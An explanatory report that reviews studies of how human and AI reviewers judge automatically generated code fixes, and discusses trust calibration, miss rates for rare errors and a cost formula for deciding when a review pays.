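Overall, students chose a correct patch 51% of the time, compared with the 36% expected by chance. They clearly had some ability to tell correct patches from incorrect ones in JavaMelody and XStream, but did no better than chance in the other two programs. For Commons Compress, one student wrote "I don't want to choose either of them", although three of the five patches were correct.

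The vulnerability in Commons Compress could cause an infinite loop. Some students objected to patches that simply removed code from the loop, while others recognised that the removed code was useless. Judging the change required understanding what the surrounding program needed. Similarly, spotting the Django error described earlier required looking at a function that the patch hadn't touched.

Before the students knew anything about the tools, they adopted SeqTrans patches 185 times, more than those of any other tool, even though SeqTrans was correct on only one of the seven vulnerabilities. They adopted its correct patch for one program, JavaMelody, and its wrong patch for another, Commons Imaging, 45 times each. Papotti and colleagues suspect that SeqTrans patches follow patterns that look like security fixes. If so, students may have been judging whether a patch looked right instead of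 working out what it did.

The students were not experienced security reviewers. Fifty-eight percent had never looked for vulnerabilities before, and the students received only 90 minutes of training in how to do it. They were also reading unfamiliar code, whereas a maintainer usually knows the project.

### A security label

In the second phase, Papotti and colleagues told the students that one of the tools specialised in security and let them change their choices. They correctly named SeqTrans as that tool to one group, but falsely named a general-purpose tool to the other.

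In both groups, students adopted more patches from the supposed security tool after learning its specialty, but many of these switches didn't help. In the group given accurate information, students switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. The information misled them because SeqTrans was wrong on six of the seven vulnerabilities. A tool's specialty is a poor indication of whether its fixes work, and the students had no figures for its error rate.

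Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, the tendency to defer to a supposed expert. They argue that a second look at the code can't explain the switches, because so many were useless or harmful. Their argument is plausible, but no group reconsidered its choices without a label, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of being asked to reconsider. The students may also have taken the new information as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

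The results don't settle whether true and false labels have the same effect. Students with the false label switched at a somewhat higher rate, but the equivalence test was inconclusive. The experiment does suggest that a claim of expertise can sway a reviewer who has already read the code and reached a verdict. The human or machine label in Bertram's much smaller study had no significant effect, but it included no claim of expertise.

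### Starting from a wrong suggestion

Developers often use a fix as a starting point and edit it instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Editing gives them more chances to discover that the fix is wrong, since they can run the program and try their own changes.

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to fix up to five real bugs in Java programs. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 Mechanical Turk workers. For each bug, they received either the name of the faulty method or one of two patches, one high-quality and one low-quality. The patches came from two early repair tools, GenProg and PAR.

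When participants were given only the bug's location, 48% of the fixes they submitted were correct. This rose to 71% with a high-quality patch and fell to 33% with a low-quality one. The gain was largest on the hardest bug, where 70% of the fixes submitted with the high-quality patch were correct. Nobody in the other two groups fixed that bug.

The fall to 33% is weaker evidence than it looks. After Tao and colleagues controlled for the bug, the type of participant and experience with Java, the harm from low-quality patches was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). The low-quality patch was also not necessarily wrong. It was the one of two patches for each bug that 85 developers and students had ranked as less acceptable in an earlier survey.

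In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) removed that ambiguity by checking beforehand whether each suggestion was correct. Their 40 participants were graduate students and senior undergraduates with a median of six years of programming experience. Each participant spent about 30 minutes on each of four real bugs. They had no suggestion for one bug and one suggestion for each of the other three, in random order: the original developers' fix, a correct fix from a repair tool, and a tool's fix that passed every test but was wrong. The tools were Recoder, SimFix and TBar, which all predate current coding agents.

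Participants didn't know which kind of suggestion they had, but the researchers warned them that passing all the tests didn't necessarily mean the bug was fixed.

| Suggestion | Submitted a correct fix | Submitted a wrong fix that passed the tests | Submitted a fix that failed the tests | Submitted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
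| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows include nine sessions twice, because for one bug the tool's fix and the developers' fix were identical.)

When given a wrong suggestion, 27 of the 40 participants submitted a wrong fix that passed the tests. Eladawy and colleagues estimate that a wrong suggestion cut the odds of a correct fix by 65%, but this effect is only weakly significant (p = 0.081). It is much more certain that wrong suggestions increased the number of wrong fixes.

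Wrong suggestions most affected people who would otherwise have given up. Fifteen participants without a suggestion submitted nothing, compared with three of those given a wrong one. A wrong fix that passes the tests usually closes a bug that would otherwise have stayed on the list of open bugs, so the next person to look has to discover the problem again.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. Participants given a wrong suggestion spent an average of 23.5 minutes on the bug, almost as long as those given none (24.9 minutes). They also rated the wrong suggestions lower in quality than the correct ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but most of them still submitted a wrong fix. Ratings alone would have made these participants seem better at recognizing wrong fixes than their submissions did.

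Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers were better at recognising wrong suggestions. In Tao's experiment, people with more Java experience produced more correct fixes overall, but within this group, those given a low-quality patch succeeded less often (45%) than those told only the bug's location (60%). Neither study included developers working on their own projects.

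Whether such a tool does more good than harm depends on its error rate. On the counts in the table, 37.5% of people fixed the bug without help, about 98% did so with a correct suggestion from a tool, and 20% did so with a wrong one. If $e$ is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the tool increases the number of correct fixes as long as

$$0.978(1-e) + 0.20e > 0.375,$$

which is true whenever $e$ is below about 77%. The number of wrong fixes that pass the tests behaves differently. Without help, 15% of people submitted one. With the tool the share is $0.675e$, which exceeds 15% once $e$ is above about 22%. Between those two error rates, people with the tool fix more bugs and also let in more wrong fixes. The exact limits depend on small samples of students and on nine bugs, but the wide range between them is notable. The share of agents' patches that *SWE-ABS* rejected, about a fifth,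 is close to the lower limit.

### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers know its code and have to live with whatever they merge, so they might be better judges. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in March 2026 with four active maintainers of Python projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, written by five AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). Counts by model indicate that 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

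The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, but acknowledges that they might have recognised a merged patch or an AI's style.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which is surprising because their own projects had already merged all of them. This makes the results for the AI patches harder to interpret, since a rejected AI patch isn't necessarily worse than what the project normally merges.

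METR corrected for this by dividing each merge rate by 0.68. Before the correction, the share of the models' patches that maintainers would merge was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. These figures imply that about 58% of all the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the patches, or 33% after the correction.

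The correction makes sense if maintainers wrongly turn away good AI patches as often as good human ones. The earlier formula for the acceptance rate can be rearranged as

$$a = (1-e)(1-f) + e(1-c),$$

where $e$ now stands for the share of patches that don't deserve to be merged. METR's human baseline provides an estimate of $f$, the false-rejection rate, of 32%. If maintainers never accept an undeserving patch, then $c = 1$, the second term disappears, and dividing $a$ by 0.68 gives the share of deserving patches.

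But maintainers probably do accept some undeserving patches, and the correction ignores this. If they accept 34% of a model's patches, METR's method gives a corrected score of 50%. But if they also accept one in ten undeserving patches, the true share of deserving patches is 41%. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. A rough 95% interval for it is 55% to 81%, which would put the same model's corrected score between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

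The correction also doesn't remove the advantage that human developers had usually been able to revise their patches in response to reviewers' comments before the project merged them, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable patches. Better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems.

A patch that a maintainer wouldn't merge may still be correct. METR asked maintainers for the main reason behind each rejection. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about details. Poor code quality is a good reason to reject a patch, but counting those rejections as detected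 errors would exaggerate how many wrong fixes maintainers catch.

For the same reason, METR's results can't provide a catch rate for plausible but wrong fixes. METR had no stronger tests or independent verdicts to show which accepted patches were wrong. The closest evidence comes from 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. Maintainers accepted a failing patch for only one of those issues. This is encouraging, but METR didn't choose the patches at random, and a patch that fails the existing tests is likely to be more obviously wrong than a wrong one that passes them.

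### When wrong fixes are rare

Wrong fixes were common in all these experiments. Half the patches Papotti's students saw were wrong, as were a third of the suggestions Eladawy's participants received. With a good tool, a reviewer might see one wrong fix in 20 or in 100. Psychologists have long known that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested how well people find a target object in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. Participants missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one than when half did, even though the targets were no harder to see.

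Part of the explanation is that reviewers interpret a clue in light of how often they expect fixes to be wrong. Suppose 40% of wrong fixes contain an odd-looking line and only 4% of correct ones do. If half of all fixes are wrong, a fix with an odd line has a 91% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 9%. A reviewer who has learned that odd lines usually turn out to be fine will investigate fewer of them. This can be sensible if investigating takes a lot of time, but it is a mistake when one bad merge does far more harm than many unnecessary checks.

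People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. After 50 good fixes in a row, a reviewer may read the next one for 30 seconds instead of five minutes, and will miss any problem that takes two minutes to find. Habit may also contribute. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff reported that the effect largely disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. Many had apparently seen the target but had already pressed the usual button.

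In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people supervise an automated system while doing other tasks. Participants were worse at noticing its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They noticed failures well when supervising was their only job. Most code reviewers have other tasks too, since they fit reviews around their own programming.

None of the code experiments described here varied how often the fixes were wrong, so applying the effect to code review is an extrapolation. Reviewing code also differs from searching an image, because a reviewer can spend several minutes on a fix, run it and ask a colleague, and has no single object to look for. Perhaps the closest evidence is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018), which found that people screening email were worse at catching malicious messages when such messages were rare. Like code review, screening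 email involves reading and judging text, but it takes much less analysis.

Researchers could directly test whether reviewers catch a smaller share of wrong fixes when wrong fixes are rare. They could give two groups of reviewers the same ten wrong fixes, mixed with ten correct fixes for one group and 190 for the other, and compare catch rates. Both groups should see the same wrong fixes because, as a tool improves, its mistakes become rarer and the remaining ones are probably subtler. A falling catch rate in ordinary work could come from either change.

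A better tool can let fewer wrong fixes through even if it makes reviewers much less alert. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 20% to 5% and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. Out of 1,000 fixes, the number of wrong ones that get through still drops from 80 to 35. If the reviewer had still caught 60%, it would have dropped to 20. The number the reviewer catches falls more sharply, from 120 to 15.

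### AI models as reviewers

Some teams now have an AI model check fixes before or instead of a person. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this in November with 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* and a later check of every label, 55 were wrong and 35 correct.

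Three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole codebase, run commands and write their own tests, but had no access to the internet, the stronger tests or the official fix. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. An unusable answer counted as a rejection.

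| Model | Wrong patches rejected, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 18 / 29 / 30 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 19 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 12 / 20 / 27 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even in the best setting, the models accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and in the worst they accepted 78%. Papotti's students rejected many patches of every kind, whereas the models accepted most correct patches and many wrong ones. Opus at high effort caught 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones, a difference of 49 points, compared with 11 for the students. This suggests that Opus was better at telling right patches from wrong ones, but the patches, programming languages and instructions all differed, and no human reviewers judged the 90 Django patches.

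More effort helped, especially for Haiku. For Opus, almost all the improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus gave verdicts on 18 patches without any recorded reasoning and accepted all of them, including six wrong ones.

Shen and colleagues estimate that if one patch in six were wrong, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91% among those it accepted. One in six is about the error rate that the *SWE-ABS* tests found among Django patches that had passed the original tests. An AI reviewer might be less prone to the rare-error effect than a person, because the model in the experiment reviewed each patch with no memory of earlier good ones. But the experiment didn't vary the error rate, so it didn't test whether the catch rate holds up when errors are rare.

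Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI model review code changes in this way, so they had a commercial reason to hope for better results. The team registered its plan for the Opus experiment in advance, but not for the other two models.

A bigger problem is that some approvals counted as misses may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the three reviewers, judged that the original issue might not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Without those 32 patches, Opus at high effort accepted eight of 23, or 35%, which is lower than 45% but still far too high for a dependable filter. Opus made these judgements alone, after the results were in, and the researchers say a person should repeat them.

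Opus also seemed to have memorized many of the official fixes during training. Given only the text of an issue, it could reproduce every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully memorized, compared with 31% where it had memorized only part of the fix. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but the issues with fully memorized fixes may also have been harder to review.

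Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the reviewer identified the defect that made the patch wrong in its comments. The model may have reasonably decided in some cases that the issue didn't require the missing behaviour, and in others it may have found a real bug and dismissed it. A team that looks only at the verdict will miss both kinds of case, but a person who reads the comments on approved fixes could catch some of the errors that the AI reviewer let through.

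## What it means for trust to match the error rate

Reviewers accept many wrong fixes and reject many correct ones, so a team needs some idea of how far reviewers should trust a tool. The usual answer is that trust should match the tool's reliability. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes trust as calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what the system can do. This is a good standard for what a reviewer should expect of a fix, but a poor rule for deciding which fixes to review, because that decision also depends on how much harm a wrong fix does, what a review costs and how good the reviewer is.

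### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on automation in settings such as aircraft, ships and factories, and gives a widely used account of the match. It treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on workload and self-confidence as well as trust.

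Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability with three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity. Suppose a tool is right on 99% of formatting fixes and 70% of fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. If 900 of every 1,000 fixes are for formatting and 100 are for concurrency, the tool gets 9 formatting fixes and 30 concurrency fixes wrong, so its overall accuracy is 96.1%.

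Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. A reviewer who expects 96% of the fixes to be right is well calibrated to the tool as a whole. But a reviewer who expects the same of the concurrency fixes overtrusts them, because 30 in 100 are wrong, not the expected four.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Another reviewer has noticed that the tool is worse at concurrency, and expects 97% of formatting fixes and 90% of concurrency fixes to be right. That reviewer's overall expectation is still almost correct, but they expect a difference of seven percentage points between the two kinds of fix when the real difference is 29.

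Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the automation or a particular occasion. A reviewer who trusts all kinds of fixes equally lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the tool's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next. The tool might be right on 70% of concurrency fixes in general, but on far fewer in a project whose tests never run two tasks at once, or in the week after a faulty update.

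| | Formatting | Concurrency | All fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the tool gets right | 99% | 70% | 96.1% |
| Expected by a reviewer with low specificity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Expected by a reviewer with low resolution | 97% | 90% | 96.3% |

A manager who compared only the last column would think both reviewers had the tool's measure. (Real reviewers seldom think in percentages, and a trust rating of five out of seven doesn't convert into one, which is a problem for measurement.)

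Lee and See also distinguish between trust based on the automation's past performance, on the process by which it works and on the purpose for which its designers built it. Only performance directly reveals an error rate. Papotti's students relied on information about purpose when they switched to the supposed security tool, and many of them switched to a wrong patch.

### When a review is worth its cost

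Two kinds of fix can have the same error rate but need different amounts of checking. Suppose a tool is wrong 1% of the time on formatting and 1% of the time on the code that decides who may log in. A reviewer should expect both kinds of fix to be right equally often, but a wrong formatting fix wastes a few minutes, while a wrong login fix could expose every account. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance applies here. Trust, understood as an expectation, can match the error rate, while reliance should also depend on the harm an error could do.

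A team can accept a fix unread or have someone review it. Let $e$ be the probability that the fix is wrong, and $L$ the harm a wrong fix does compared with leaving the original fault in place. Accepting the fix unread then causes harm $eL$ on average.

A review costs $c$ whatever the verdict. (In the earlier formulas $c$ was the catch rate, which is now $s$.) The reviewer still lets through a share $1-s$ of the wrong fixes. They also reject a share $f$ of the correct ones, and each rejection of a correct fix costs $D$, the value the fix would have had. The average cost with a review is

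$$c + e(1-s)L + (1-e)fD.$$

The review pays when this is less than $eL$, which simplifies to

$$esL > c + (1-e)fD.$$

On the left is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and on the right is the cost of the review, including the correct fixes that it loses. Solving for the error rate at which the two sides are equal gives the break-even point:

$$e^* = \frac{c + fD}{sL + fD}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a review costs $20, a wrong fix does $2,000 of harm, and losing a correct fix costs $100. If the reviewer catches 60% of wrong fixes and rejects 4% of correct ones, review breaks even at an error rate of 24/1,204, or about 2.0%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong fixes and still rejects 4% of correct ones, the break-even error rate rises to 24/276, or about 8.7%.

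The harm done by a wrong fix usually has the largest effect on the break-even rate and is the hardest number to estimate. With the better reviewer, the break-even rate is about 19% if a wrong fix does $200 of harm and 0.2% if it does $20,000. A team that knows its tool's error rate is 2.0%, but knows the harm only to within a factor of ten, still can't say whether the tool needs review. The harm can even be negative. For a serious vulnerability, one of the partially correct patches in Papotti's experiment may be better than no patch.

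The formula can also be used to calculate the value of specificity. For simplicity, suppose that both kinds of fix in the earlier example have the same costs. At the tool's overall error rate of 3.9%, reviewing everything saves about $23,000 per 1,000 fixes compared with reviewing nothing. But the formatting fixes have an error rate of 1%, which is below the break-even rate, so reviewing them loses about $10,800. A team that reviewed only the concurrency fixes would save about $33,700 and read a tenth as many fixes.

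### When the reviewer cannot improve on the tool

A higher error rate is a reason for more review only if the reviewer can recognise the tool's mistakes. Reviewer B in the first section caught 6% of wrong fixes and rejected 6.8% of correct ones. With the costs above and an error rate of 5%, B's reviews prevent $6 of harm per fix and cost about $26, so the team would be wrong to pay for them even if it had good reason to distrust the tool.

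A high catch rate doesn't make up for rejecting too many correct fixes. A reviewer with the 90% catch rate and 78% false-rejection rate of Papotti's students would have a break-even rate of 5.2%, much higher than that of the reviewer who catches only 60%.

A third option is to reject all the tool's fixes and leave the faults for someone to repair by hand. Accepting fixes unread beats this option only when $(1-e)D > eL$. With $D$ at $100 and $L$ at $2,000, that means an error rate below 4.8%. If the 60% reviewer checks the fixes, the tool is worth using up to an error rate of about 8.5%. With that reviewer, the best policy is therefore to accept fixes unread below 2.0%, review them between 2.0% and about 8.5%, and stop using the tool above that.

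For the reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong fixes, review is never the best choice, whatever the error rate. Review beats unread acceptance only once the error rate reaches 8.7%, but switching the tool off becomes the better choice at 4.8%. Reviewing the concurrency fixes in the example is much better than accepting them unread, but 30% of them are wrong, so a reviewer would have to catch about 92% of the wrong ones to make the tool worth using for that kind of bug. These limits depend heavily on the assumed costs and would be much higher if a correct fix were worth $5,000.

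Research on other kinds of automation suggests that people often make poor use of a good aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises the common finding that when automation is more reliable than the person using it, the two together do better than the person alone but worse than the automation alone. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which people decided whether a signal was present, using an aid that gave its answer and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if signals were present in half the trials and it favoured neither answer. People working with the aid still performed poorly, close to the least efficient ways of combining two opinions that the researchers modelled, and were much less efficient than pairs of people.

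Like the visual searches described earlier, detecting a signal is much simpler than reviewing code, so these results may not apply to code review. But they undermine the assumption that adding a person to a reliable tool can only help.

### When errors come together

The break-even formula treats each fix separately, and an error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across pull requests. The earlier example of a pull request with 25 fixes assumed that each fix had an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If the tool instead repeated one mistake across all 25 fixes in 5% of pull requests and made no mistakes in the rest, the error rate would still be 5%, and the average pull request would still contain 1.25 wrong fixes.

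A reviewer should treat the two tools differently. When the tool repeats one mistake, a reviewer who finds one wrong fix can reject all 25, so reading the first fix carefully is worth far more than the formula gives, and reading the other 24 adds little. When the mistakes are independent, each fix needs its own check. The repeated mistake can also do more damage, because people and backup systems that could handle one failure every two weeks can't handle 25 services failing on the same afternoon.

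Clustering also makes the tool's past record less informative. Suppose a team has checked 1,000 fixes from 40 pull requests and found 50 wrong. If the errors are independent, a 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. If they all came from two pull requests, the team has in effect seen two failures in 40 trials, and the interval runs from about 1.4% to 16.5%. Reviewers and managers could reasonably be less sure of the tool in the second case, even though the number of wrong fixes is the same.

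There is little evidence on how people respond to clustered errors. Sanchez noted in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that earlier research had focused on the error rate and almost completely ignored how errors are distributed in time.

### Sending only some fixes to a reviewer

The formula also works for a single fix, given an estimate of its chance of being wrong. With the costs above and the 60% reviewer, a fix with a 1% chance of being wrong could be accepted without review, one with a 5% chance could go to the reviewer, and one with a 30% chance could be discarded. The obvious source for these estimates is the model that wrote the fix.

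A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability. The simplest confidence score averages these probabilities over the whole fix. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for code revision because most of a revised passage is routine. Suppose a fix has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a probability of 99.9% and one, the name of the function to call, has a probability of 30%. The average is 99.2%, despite the low probability of the token that mattered. Lin and colleagues therefore tested a score that uses only the lowest token probability, which here would be 30%.

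Neither number is yet an estimate of the chance that the fix is correct. To get one, Lin and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past fixes with known outcomes and uses it to convert each raw score into a probability of success. They tested the method on 777 ordinary bugs, 1,041 security vulnerabilities and 900 requests from human code reviewers, with 14 open models from 2023 and 2024.

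The whole-fix averages were often so similar for correct and incorrect fixes that the fitted curve was almost flat and every fix received nearly the same score. For vulnerabilities, this happened with the average token probability for 11 of the 14 models when a fix counted as correct if it cleared the scanner's alarm without raising another. A constant score can match the tool's overall success rate perfectly, but, like the reviewer's expectation that 96% of all fixes are right, it can't help anyone choose which fixes to read.

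The lowest token probability did much better. On ordinary bugs, the average gap between the score and the share of fixes that proved correct was 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the definition of correct, and the scores covered a much wider range. On requests from human reviewers, the gap was 6 to 26 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that such requests can have several good answers, so a low probability may mean only that the model had alternatives.

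Fitting separate curves to groups of similar examples, a statistical form of functional specificity, reduced the gap for most models on these requests. For CodeLlama-70B, one of the strongest models in the study, the gap fell from 21 points to 10 when only an exact match with the reference counted as correct. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Lin and colleagues report the grouping settings that scored best on their calibration measures. But they also found that a fifth to two-fifths of the new examples were enough to choose good settings.

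An average gap of 4 to 8 points is respectable for many purposes, but it is too large to separate a fix with a 1% chance of being wrong from one with a 5% chance. The scores were also too low. The break-even rate of 2.0% requires a minimum score of 98%, but for CodeLlama-70B's fixes to ordinary bugs, a team could set the minimum no higher than 73% and still expect at least that share of the remaining fixes to match the reference. Such scores could help a team rank fixes or discard the worst, but they couldn't justify merging any fix unread. Newer models may do better, though Lin and colleagues' method needs access to token probabilities, and some variants need more of the model's internals, which most commercial models don't expose.

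A score is also calibrated only to a particular definition of a correct fix, so a team needs to choose a definition before asking whether trust matches the error rate. Llama-3.1-70B cleared the scanner's alarm on 72.9% of the vulnerabilities, but only 9.7% of its fixes exactly matched the developers' version. Its error rate is about 27% by the first definition and about 90% by the second. The true rate is probably between them, since a fix can clear the alarm and be wrong, or differ from the developers' and be right. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem with software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. The software's accuracy could look very high or very low depending on the method of analysis.

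Google has tried a different approach, in which separate model calls judge whether a repair is likely to succeed. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 174 human-reported bugs at Google. Before the repair agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates whether the agent will succeed. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't run, which is called abstention. After the agent has written a patch, the system runs builds and tests. A model then describes what a correct fix should do, without seeing the actual fix. Another call compares the patch with that description and gives a verdict and a confidence score.

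Without either filter, 11% of the agent's attempts passed a test that Google had withheld. Abstention raised this to 21%. Using both filters at the strictest setting, which kept only patches with confidence scores in the top tenth, raised it to 53% but left patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs. A looser setting left patches for 25 bugs, with a success rate of 35%.

Developers saw far fewer bad patches, but they also lost good ones. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published percentages imply that abstention kept 17 of those 47 and dropped the other 30. The agent probably fixed some of those 30 only once or twice in 20 attempts. In terms of the break-even formula, the filter has a high false-rejection rate. This may be acceptable if developers' time is scarce and the dropped bugs return to the ordinary queue.

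Even after the strictest filter, 47% of the patches were wrong, so the filter can help decide which patches are worth reviewing but not which ones can skip review. Choosing patches to review also doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. Cambronero and colleagues point out that abstention works as long as patches that are more likely to succeed get higher scores. A rule for skipping review does need accurate probabilities, because it compares each one with a cost.

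The filter's benefit varied with the kind of bug. For 198 null-pointer bugs, in which a program tries to use an object that isn't there, the strictest validation raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. But it didn't help with 17 data races, a type of concurrency bug in which two parts of a program use the same data at once in an unsafe way. Discarding patches that failed a test for the race had already made the remaining ones 3.1 times as likely to be acceptable. With validation added, they were only 2.4 to 3.0 times as likely. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that many patches prevented the race by adding a lock, which makes one part of the program wait for another. Such a patch fixes the race, so it can pass validation, but a developer may reject it because it makes too much of the program wait. With only 17 bugs, the small decline could be chance. Still, the team in the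 earlier example would most want reliable estimates for concurrency fixes, and these results show no sign that the filter provides them.

### Whether people's trust follows errors

Most teams have no calibrated score, so reviewers have to form their own view of how often the tool is wrong. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance.

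If code reviewers react similarly, a few obviously bad concurrency fixes could lead a team to reject formatting fixes that are right 99% of the time. An explanation of the errors might limit the distrust to concurrency fixes, because a reviewer who knows that the tool can't test simultaneous tasks has no new reason to doubt its other fixes. However, an explanation doesn't make the tool more accurate, so if it raises trust in all the fixes, it improves calibration only if trust was too low before.

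People can also keep relying on an aid that is too unreliable to help them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, citing work by Wickens and Dixon from 2007, puts the threshold at a reliability of about 75%. People depend less on automation as it gets worse, but below this threshold some still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it. Together with the results from Dzindolet and colleagues, this suggests that trust often varies less than reliability does, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's terms. People may trust good aids too little and bad ones too much.

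The 75% figure shouldn't become a standard for automated fixes. It comes from diagnostic aids, where a person judges whether something is wrong and would be right about half the time by guessing. Guessing would produce a correct patch less often than that. As the counts from Eladawy's experiment showed, the point at which a repair tool stops helping also depends on whether a team cares more about gaining correct fixes or keeping out wrong ones.

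Code reviewers also don't find out promptly whether they were right. A reviewer who judges the tool by their own verdicts will mistake their rejection rate for the tool's error rate. Reviewers A and B in the first section would both conclude that the tool was wrong 6.8% of the time. That is close to the true rate of 5%, even though B missed nearly all the wrong fixes. B would discover this only by learning of later failures, and a wrong fix may not fail for months.

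Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's changed relatively little. They also describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, only as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. A team's most sceptical reviewer may therefore not be the one who catches the most wrong fixes.

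## How trust calibration is measured

To tell whether a reviewer's trust matches a tool's error rate, researchers need to measure both in comparable units. They have tried questionnaires, counts of accepted and rejected advice, signal detection statistics and scores for stated probabilities.

Reviewers A and B from the first section both approved 932 of the same 1,000 fixes, but A rejected 30 of the 50 wrong ones and B only 3. Questionnaires can't reliably distinguish the two reviewers. The other measures can, but only if it's known which of the rejected fixes were wrong, and a team's ordinary records don't include that information.

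### Trust questionnaires

A questionnaire records stated trust. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found that researchers most often make up their own scale, typically a single question about how much the person trusts the system. The most popular scale with a published source is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, whose journal paper appeared in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all 12:

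$$T = \frac{1}{12}\left[\sum_{\text{trust}} x_i + \sum_{\text{distrust}} (8 - x_j)\right].$$

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the scale from studies of words, described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped select words related to trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and participants in a third study judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers then sorted the words into clusters and based the scale's 12 statements on those clusters. An expert review in George Mason University's database of trust scales notes that participants rated words, not statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before the scale was published.

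Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues later found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings (*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, 2019). An average of 5 out of 7 therefore doesn't show that a team trusts its tool more than it distrusts it. Comparing two groups' scores on the same survey is safer, provided the skew affects both equally.

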